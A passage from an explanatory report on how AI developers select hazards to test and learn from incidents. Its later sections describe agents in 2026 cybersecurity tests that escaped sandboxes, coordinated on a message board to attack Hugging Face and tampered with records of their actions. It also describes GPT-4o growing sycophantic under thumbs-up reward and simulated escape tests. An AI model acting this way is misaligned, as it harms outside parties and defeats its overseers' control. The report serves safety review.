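The formula again gives about 30, half the true number. The teams' lists overlap a lot because both teams looked in the same places, but in the formula, a large overlap means that little is left to find.

Using teams with different specialisms can cause the opposite error. If engineers found 20 hazards and counsellors found 15, with only three in common, the estimate would be 100, which could be far too high. But the company would have 32 hazards to work with instead of 25, which matters more than an accurate estimate. If neither team could find hazards that arise in pupils' homes, the estimate would be the same whether there were ten such hazards or a thousand.

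### Estimating whether the next finding will be new

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only one set of findings. Suppose testers record 60 failures of the chatbot and sort them into kinds, and 12 are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 12/60 = 0.2. This is because if one of the 60 were set aside at random, there would be a 12 in 60 chance that the other 59 contained nothing like it, so that it would have counted as new.

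Sixty findings are too few for much confidence in the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee on the error. With 95 per cent confidence, an estimate from 60 findings is within 0.67 of the true value, which hardly narrows it down. This is the worst case and the error is usually smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of about 0.07 would take 6,000 findings.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting differently worded versions of the same thing separately inflates the estimate. If six of the 12 single findings were really three pairs, such as a late alert on Saturday and a late alert on Sunday, the estimate would fall to 6/60 = 0.1. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) acknowledges that there is no single right way to group failures,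 so the company should write its grouping rules before it starts counting.

If a team recalculates the estimate after every test and stops the first time it looks low, the low estimate may be due to luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that allows repeated checking. It gives an upper limit that, with a chosen level of confidence, holds at every point in the testing, so the team can stop as soon as the limit is low enough.

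They tried it on records of 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, using an AI judge to find failures and sorting these into 538 categories. Over 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session would show a new category fell from about 15 per cent to below 10 per cent. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that it was below 10 per cent. The fall was slow partly because the categories were so narrow. At most 1,033 sessions had failures, which is fewer than two per category.

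Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for severity, so a remaining 1 per cent chance could be the chance of a spelling mistake or of a death. The method also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. If the tutoring company runs its tests on empty accounts, its estimate could fall almost to zero without a single test of distress that develops slowly.

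## Comparing the hazard list with incident records

Two search teams with the same training can overlook the same hazards, so the tutoring company also needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, such as public databases of AI incidents. If newspapers keep reporting a kind of harm that isn't on the company's list, the list has a gap. A lack of such reports is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because many harms never make the news.

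Researchers mostly use three databases:

- The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on members of the public, who mostly send in news articles, and on human editors. It accepts near misses as well as actual harm.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents, along with "hazards" that could plausibly have led to one.
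- AIAAIC, which people curate by hand, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public.

### How to make the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which incidents are relevant. The tutoring company might take those that involve text chatbots and people under 18.
2. Merge duplicate entries and draw a random sample.
3. Have two people independently assign each incident to a hazard on the list or to "none of these".
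4. Compare each hazard's share of the incidents with the attention it gets in testing.
5. Read every incident under "none of these" and decide whether it reveals a missing hazard.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Duplicates can arise because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can record a lawsuit filed a year after a death as a second incident.

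Suppose the tutoring company samples 50 incidents and gets these invented results.

| Hazard on the list | Incidents | Tests today | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a harmful reply | 16 | 1 | Keeps the test |
| A pupil relies on the chatbot in place of friends | 14 | 0 | Reopens the decision not to test |
| A pupil is in danger and no adult knows | 9 | 1 | Adds the four-week histories |
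| The chatbot reveals private details | 4 | 1 | Checks that the test fits the product |
| The chatbot gets sums wrong | 0 | 1 | Keeps the test, since no newspaper reports wrong sums |
| None of these | 7 | – | Reads all seven |

Three of the seven leftover incidents concern software that wrongly flagged pupils for cheating, a kind of software the company doesn't sell. In the other four, pupils had a chatbot write cruel messages about a classmate. This hazard was missing from the company's list because the company had considered only harm to the pupils who use its product.

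A small sample of incident records can easily miss an uncommon kind of incident. A kind that makes up 4 per cent of the records has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, and about a 2 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

### Incidents that fit no category

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand, starting from categories published by earlier researchers. Only one kind of harm fitted none of them. Several magazines had received so many machine-written submissions that their editors closed the online submission pages. The researchers called this "overburdening ecosystems" and included it in their final list of 41 harms. Testers would be unlikely to discover it by grading a model's answers, because each story may be harmless on its own. Most of the incidents harmed people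 who had not used the AI system themselves, like the classmate in the invented example.

When every incident fits a category, the categories may be too broad. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes a review of 133 incidents from the AIID, all of which fitted its taxonomy. But 81 of them (61 per cent) went under "misuse", and a category that large could include several new hazards that the taxonomy doesn't list separately.

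Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured how much the breadth of the categories affects such a comparison. They compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, coding both with the same 24 risk types. They had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of them, the company disclosed the relevant risk type neither before the incident nor in its next filing. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share fell to 42 per cent. When any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, it fell to 26 per cent.

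The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures but in only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the press or to democratic processes. Companies have to use the filings to disclose risks that could cost investors money, not to list hazards for testing, so a company may test for risks it doesn't disclose. The study is still a good model of the procedure because the researchers wrote their codebook before coding, merged duplicates across all three databases, and had a person check a sample of the language model's labels.

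Incidents can also supply test material even when they add no new hazard to the list. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) built a hazard list from experts' guidelines and then checked it against 90 incidents involving children. Most fitted the existing categories, which Kong attributes to people reporting extreme cases. Kong then had a language model turn 13 incidents about education into 65 unsafe prompts. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter meant to flag unsafe messages, missed about half of them. However, 37 of the prompts were about cheating, because most of the 13 incidents were. A company that builds its tests this way will concentrate on the hazards that the news media cover most.

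### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI risks described by developers and researchers with recorded incidents. For developers, it uses model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, as they stood in July 2024. For researchers, it uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The incidents are the 869 in the AIID up to January 2025. The paper sorts all three sets into the same seven categories, four of which appear here.

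| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44 per cent) and about models that fail or lack ability (37 per cent). These categories made up 27 and 24 per cent of incidents, so the developers were worrying about real problems. But they said little about malicious use, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents.

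Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use. The evidence about developers is fairly strong, but the 4 per cent figure should be interpreted with caution. Only 14 per cent of the model cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were just the blank template. Rao and colleagues also counted a risk again each time someone copied it from another card, so the figure partly reflects which cards people copied most.

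The evidence about researchers is weaker because people categorised the repository's risks, while GPT-4o, a language model, categorised the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository, it labelled as malicious use 32 risks that people had put elsewhere, about 3 per cent of the repository. Labelling could therefore account for much of the five-percentage-point gap, unless GPT-4o missed malicious use about as often as it wrongly applied that label.

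Comparing these shares also has a more basic problem, because a hazard list needs to mention scams only once, however common they are. A framework that lists fraud on only one of its 50 lines still covers the hazard. The shares are therefore better evidence of whether testers give a listed hazard enough attention than of whether the list is complete.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms show the opposite gap, which need not be a mistake by the researchers. If translators gradually lose work over ten years, there may never be a single incident for a newspaper to report. Rao and colleagues therefore describe the researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking. That is plausible, but the database can't confirm it, because incident reports would be scarce whether the researchers were right or had exaggerated the danger. Employment figures or records of water use would be much better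 evidence. A company would be misusing the data if it dropped such a hazard because it made up only 4 per cent of incidents.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the incident study closest to the invented chatbot. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed someone under 18, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. It classifies each incident by its primary failure, meaning the one most directly involved in the harm.

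| Where the main failure arose | Incidents | Share | Largest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisations and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of the setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | General unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Two people coded the incidents. On a sample of 150, their agreement on the type of failure had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. The totals in the table may be more reliable than that figure suggests. The coders had most trouble telling broken norms from broken regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row, so mixing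 them up would not change the row's total.

The rule of one failure per incident has a larger effect. When a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed a pupil, the coders recorded a model failure, although nobody had checked the alarm before the police responded. A coder who gave more weight to that missing check would have put the incident in the first row. The counts therefore don't show how many incidents a better model would have prevented.

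Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether the systems had passed safety benchmarks before they harmed children, though the study's title implies that they had. The researchers ran no benchmarks on the systems and didn't record who made or deployed them, so nobody could use the dataset to look up earlier scores. The incidents also involve driverless taxis, video recommendations and apps that produce fake nude images, for which a typical language-model benchmark would mean little. The paper's argument that a model can pass every benchmark and still do serious harm in a school is persuasive, but the incident counts show where reported harm arises and don't measure how the systems had performed in tests.

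Testing could still have found some of the problems classed as "deployment failures". One of the paper's examples is a Snapchat chatbot that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester could have found this by opening such an account. Testing a model on its own would miss many of the 779 incidents, but testing the finished product with realistic users might catch a good number of them.

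For the tutoring company, the overall shares are less useful than the relevant rows. A third of the incidents involve sexualised images of children or sexual exploitation, but the company's hypothetical chatbot produces only text. The coders did, however, attribute 146 incidents mainly to overreliance or to designs that make a machine seem like a person, so the company would struggle to defend its decision not to test for the hazard to lonely pupils.

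### How incidents get into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record. That record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

Small differences at each filter can produce large differences in the final counts. Suppose two hazards each harm 1,000 people, and each of the six filters lets through 80 per cent of cases of the first, which is sudden and shocking, but only 40 per cent of the second, which is slow and hard to trace. The database would contain about 1,000 × 0.8⁶ = 262 cases of the first and 1,000 × 0.4⁶ = 4 of the second. Anyone who read those counts as a measure of harm would think the first hazard was about 64 times as bad.

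The filters favour dramatic events with a clear link to AI and an English-speaking victim who can attract attention. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces a single event to report. They also note that no child's own account appears in their data, because every case comes through a journalist, a lawyer, a regulator or a company. The sisters who share a tablet would almost certainly not appear in any of the databases.

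A few people also have a large influence on what gets into the records. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent the AIID 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Companies know about many failures that outsiders don't, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while the accidents became less frequent. A database built from newspapers could have made flying seem to be getting more dangerous. With AI, public interest may raise the counts, while familiar failures may go unrecorded because they are no longer news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects in the AIID and suggests that underreporting is by far the larger.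 A hazard's share of recorded incidents can also fall simply because another kind of story has become popular.

### Why incident shares are not risk rates

Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from incident databases alone, because the databases don't record how often people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating both use and harm to answer a question with a fixed form: among certain people or conversations exposed to a possible harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? The tutoring company could ask, "Among pupils who tell the chatbot about a danger, how many cases each term go a full day without an adult knowing?"

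The main example concerns American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. The harmful event is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
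| Harmful replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful replies rose because many more people were using them. A developer needs the rate of harmful replies to judge whether its safeguards work, and a health service needs the total to plan for patients. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. Only half of its 12 entries for 2025 were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and general reports.

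The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same proportion of users had such conversations throughout both years and that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. They estimated the quality of replies from OpenAI's own tests on especially difficult conversations, so 60 in 100 is probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend could still be right if the errors were similar in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell. They couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

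Incident records can't show a severe harm that hasn't happened yet. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in ten years of records. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore not a reason for a developer to remove engineered viruses, or loss of control over a powerful model, from its hazard list. Other dangerous industries get some warning by collecting reports of near misses. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AI has no widely used system for doing so.

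### What better records would hold

Most public entries also contain too little detail to design a test from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, with the cause recorded only as "distributional bias".

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains more detailed records on AI agents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records, covering 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a supporting quotation, and they mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't settle it. They also separate harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible.

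| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Readers could easily misread the registry without this distinction. Among cases in which a generative AI agent took the harmful action, 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those with simple assistants. This difference largely reflects how the cases became public, because most of the records on assistants are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed before anyone came to harm. It is therefore not strong evidence against autonomy.

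The registry is most useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, one of the prompt-injection tests in the audit of agent benchmarks. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker, and they correspond to only three of the registry's 12 kinds of target. The registry's 92 failures with no attacker include cases where agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. A company could get a perfect score on InjecAgent without testing for any of these. This comparison works without knowing how often failures occur, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a kind of failure exists.

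The registry's compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. One person assigned the original labels, and the second reviewer could see those labels. Like the other databases, the registry can't provide failure rates.

In 390 of the 487 incident records, it is unclear from the source whether a safeguard worked, and no record has adequate information about which tools the agent had permission to use. Developers usually have this information in their logs. New laws will require them to report some serious incidents, but mostly to authorities that have no duty to publish the reports. To show why a hazard went untested, a record would also need to include whether the developer had listed the hazard beforehand and which test, if any, was supposed to catch it.

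## Tracing single incidents back to the missing test

For a few incidents, the developers have published enough about their own testing for an outsider to work out why a hazard went untested.

### Five questions for a review

A reviewer can ask five questions about an incident:

1. What was the hazard?
2. Had anyone named it beforehand?
3. Had anyone selected it for testing?
4. Could the test have reached it?
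5. Did anyone act on the warnings?

A "no" to any of the last four questions points to one of the four kinds of omission. The reviewer should continue after the first "no", because one incident often involves several omissions and warnings can come from outside the tests.

The answer to the first question affects all the others. Suppose the invented chatbot tells a pupil that dropping maths is a brave decision, and she drops it. If the reviewer describes the hazard as "the chatbot praises a pupil for dropping maths", the description is so narrow that nobody will have named it before, while "the chatbot gives bad advice" is so broad that everybody will have. "The chatbot endorses a pupil's decision because she wants it to" is specific enough to test, and someone could have written it down without foreseeing the incident.

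Findings about what people knew should rest on minutes, test plans and alerts from before the incident, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having worried about it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a different kind of review, in which companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would try to find out what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. A company needs that review to repair the model, but it also needs the five questions to improve its choice of tests.

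### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) answers most of the review questions. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but nobody had selected it for testing. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and the experts who tried the model by hand weren't told to look for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although a flattering chatbot can also harm people who have no bad intentions.

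The results of the tests that OpenAI did run looked good. One was an A/B test, which compared a small group of users trying the new version with other users, on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. But OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training this update. A model that learned to flatter would therefore tend to earn more reward in training and then more approval in the test.

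Some expert testers also warned that the model felt "slightly off", although some of them were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good figures and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The case therefore involves three of the four omissions: OpenAI did not select the hazard for testing, its existing tests could not detect it, and it did not act on the warning. A longer hazard list would not have helped. OpenAI is the only source for this account, so readers can't check how strongly the testers expressed their doubts.

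Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published document on the model's safety testing, shows part of the result, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes its figures. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. The A/B measurement matters more for this review because it adds the signal that the April test lacked.

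A fixed set of messages is easy to rerun before every launch, but it may not address the fault that OpenAI identified first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Tests for emotional reliance took longer to arrive. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was researching the subject but had not made it part of the launch process. OpenAI created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with an update released on 3 October. GPT-5 came out between those dates. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI had identified the hazard but did not select it for testing during those five months.

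### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, or tried to, during tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported cases. These tests measure the most a model can do, so testers switch off some of its usual safeguards. Running the tests created the hazard that an agent would act against a real system outside the test. The score could not reveal this because it depended only on whether the agent solved the challenge.

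In a technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes several warnings it had. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The table shows what followed, according to OpenAI.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
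| 5 July | A second alert led to evidence that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. | It took the service offline, and over two days blocked the known weaknesses. |
| 7 July | – | It resumed cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents found another way onto the internet. | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | – |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity. | It investigated and told Hugging Face the next day. |

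Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

This omission is mainly of the fourth kind, a hazard found but not acted on. OpenAI responded in July by closing particular weaknesses, but it left in place the conditions that had led agents to look for them. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response, so the record of missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own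 account.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes the first three as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values. By 9 September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks.

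This change affects the remedy. Under the July explanation, the main remedies are a check of the network and closer monitoring. The September explanation adds new tests of the model. A company that closed its review after a week would have missed the need for those tests.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, but its tests had not covered the conditions that brought out the severe forms. Anthropic says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It also had not closely tracked the biased reasoning from one training run to the next.

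The hazard posed by the test environment itself was a separate omission. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The July report suggests that a test may look harmless because every company in it is fictional. Of the hazards at the three organisations, this is probably the closest to one that nobody had identified, although the published accounts don't rule out that an employee had raised it.

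Anthropic also made a release decision that resembles OpenAI's in 2025. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The first version's training included exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. The second version's training left them out, and its alignment scores were slightly worse, though within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave a pleasant experience more weight than a weak warning, but Anthropic's warning was weak enough that many careful teams would have made the same choice.

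AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. None of these actions is known to have caused real harm. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had therefore identified the hazard but, relying on an outdated decision, had not selected it for testing. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident on 21 July. AISI had little time to change its testing programme in those four days, but enough to ask whether a similar incident could happen in a test it was already running.

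In Anthropic's cases, checking the network from inside the test environment before the test began would probably have exposed the open connection. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents exploited a weakness that nobody knew about. Someone would have had to watch those runs and stop them. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

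### Tests built from the incidents

Anthropic has added three simulated scenarios to its pre-release tests. In the scenario most like Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the second, which covers ordinary software work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. The third imitates the attack on Hugging Face, and none of Anthropic's released models carried it out.

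The percentages are hard to interpret. The program running the scenarios tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. In the first scenario, the models did serious harm only when they believed that some part of the situation was fake, and they were right. The important question is whether they would do the same if that belief were wrong, which a simulation can't fully show.

The second scenario is the most useful to imitate because it changes the setting. Rebuilding last summer's incident only shows a company whether that incident would happen again. Anthropic moved the same temptation into data engineering and other software work, and found that the behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises.

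OpenAI has a related test, a *honeypot*, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later clarified how the honeypot relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The relationship to training matters because a model may pass a test that resembles its training without behaving well anywhere else.

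### Harm that builds over weeks

Jiao and colleagues examine one of the best-known deaths linked to a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner. They draw on a 2024 news report about a 14-year-old who developed a relationship with a character on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. They class the main failure as overreliance or a misleadingly human design, and list the lack of any route to crisis help as a contributing factor. These are the researchers' judgements from published reports, not court findings, and the study makes no claims about cause.

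A test that grades one reply at a time can't detect this hazard, as in the invented example of the chatbot and the lonely pupils. That answers the fourth review question. The second and third remain open because the study doesn't record which hazards the company had listed or tested for. A reviewer should write "unknown" for both rather than assume negligence.

More is public about OpenAI, but some of it is allegation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, cites filings from the Raine family's lawsuit, in which the family alleges that the GPT-5 system card indicated a badly inadequate system for testing the behaviours that could lead to such tragedies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) confirms only that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when GPT-5 launched. Neither source shows that a better test would have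 prevented a death.

Long use creates two different problems for testers. The first is repeated exposure. Suppose 99.9 per cent of a chatbot's replies to a distressed teenager are acceptable, which would be an excellent test result. A teenager who receives 20 replies a day for 100 days gets 2,000 of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

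A company can calculate this from a test of single replies, as long as it knows how much people use the product.

The second problem is that a relationship can become harmful even if each of the 2,000 replies is acceptable on its own, and no calculation from single replies will reveal that harm. Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions, which is an improvement, but the relationship in their case lasted for months, so a test of one session would still be too short.

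Developers have added some relevant tests. OpenAI's test set on emotional reliance checks that a model does not encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe scenarios where the danger emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that Astra applies age limits more consistently for users under 18. These tests are closer to the hazard, but "wider context" could mean anything from a few messages to months of conversation. Anthropic is extending its tests of agents to runs of thousands of steps, but those agents are working on tasks rather than acting as companions.

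A program playing the teenager can't become lonely, even in a test that lasts for months. The tutoring company could use such a test to check whether the chatbot encourages a pupil to see friends, tries to prolong conversations, or gets an adult involved. But to find out whether pupils are becoming dependent, the company has to follow real pupils, with their consent and with someone ready to step in.

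### Whether hindsight makes omissions look avoidable

A reviewer who knows the outcome can pick out the one discussion, odd test result or alert that pointed to it. People at the time had to find that sign among hundreds of others that led nowhere. Reviewing incidents in hindsight can therefore make any of them look like a failure to test the obvious.

The Hugging Face case provides some support. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the three outside investigators lists five things she had got badly wrong even after OpenAI's first disclosure. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled, and thought the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, when they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. She also had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for the group or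 to tamper with records of their actions. If an expert could not guess what had happened even after the incident, it would be unfair to expect an analyst to predict it.

However, people at OpenAI already knew some of what surprised her. A team there had noticed the message board in May. The objection is therefore weakest for warnings that can be dated. OpenAI says that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, though it adds that this is clear only with hindsight.

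Even a dated warning deserves some caution, because reviewers seldom count the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose 5 in every 100 updates to a chatbot are harmful. Testers say something feels wrong with 4 of those 5 and with 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Of their 23 warnings, 19 are false alarms, so a manager who overrules the testers will usually be right. But an update they warn about has a 17 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 5 per cent for updates overall.

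That would easily justify delaying an update for a few days to find out why it feels wrong, but not cancelling every update that does. OpenAI described its choice in April 2025 as whether to withhold the update based only on subjective impressions. It could also have asked the testers what felt off and written 50 prompts to check. A fair reviewer would want to know what testers had said about the earlier GPT-4o updates that caused no trouble.

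### What an analysis beforehand could have named

An analyst can identify a dangerous state of the system without predicting everything that happens in an incident. In each of these cases, an analyst could plausibly have identified the state but would probably have missed many of the details.

| Case | Plausible beforehand | Unlikely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The model learns to agree with users because they reward agreement. | Several changes that each looked beneficial combine to make it much worse. |
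| Cybersecurity tests | An agent attacks a real system because the network is open or its task is impossible. | Hundreds of agents organise a joint attack through a message board. |
| Companion chatbots | A teenager comes to depend on a character, and no adult learns of a crisis. | Which users are in the most danger, and when. |

Independent evidence supports the middle column. Researchers had reported in 2022 that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had built its isolated test environment partly to prevent uncontrolled network activity, and AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it. An analyst applying STPA to the cybersecurity tests would have asked when the command "start the test" could be dangerous, and an open network is one of the more obvious answers.

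A list of 200 hazards, though, will contain most things that later go wrong. A stricter standard is whether the analysis would have ranked the hazard high enough to be tested. The open network would probably have met that standard, since the possible harm was serious and the check was quick. It is less clear that flattery would have. In early 2025, many teams would have scored it as an irritation, and OpenAI says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was much less common a year earlier. A low severity rating for flattery might have been reasonable in 2024 but wrong by April 2025.

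After an incident, the tutoring company can check whether the hazard only looks obvious in hindsight. It could give the chatbot's design documents from before the incident to an analyst who hasn't heard what happened, and ask for a ranked list of hazards. If the incident was widely reported, it could instead ask a language model whose training data ends before the event. If the hazard ranks near the top, the company missed something it could have found. If the hazard is missing or ranks 90th, the company should still add a test, but it has less reason to blame the people who wrote the original list.

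## Recording what was not tested and when to look again

A reviewer can judge an omission fairly only if someone wrote down at the time what the team knew and why it skipped the test. Meeting minutes seldom record this well. The invented tutoring company's minutes show that the team discussed lonely pupils, but not who decided to move on or whether anyone meant to come back to the subject.

### What the record should contain

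To judge a developer's choice of tests, a reader needs:

1. the hazard list, and the people and methods that produced it
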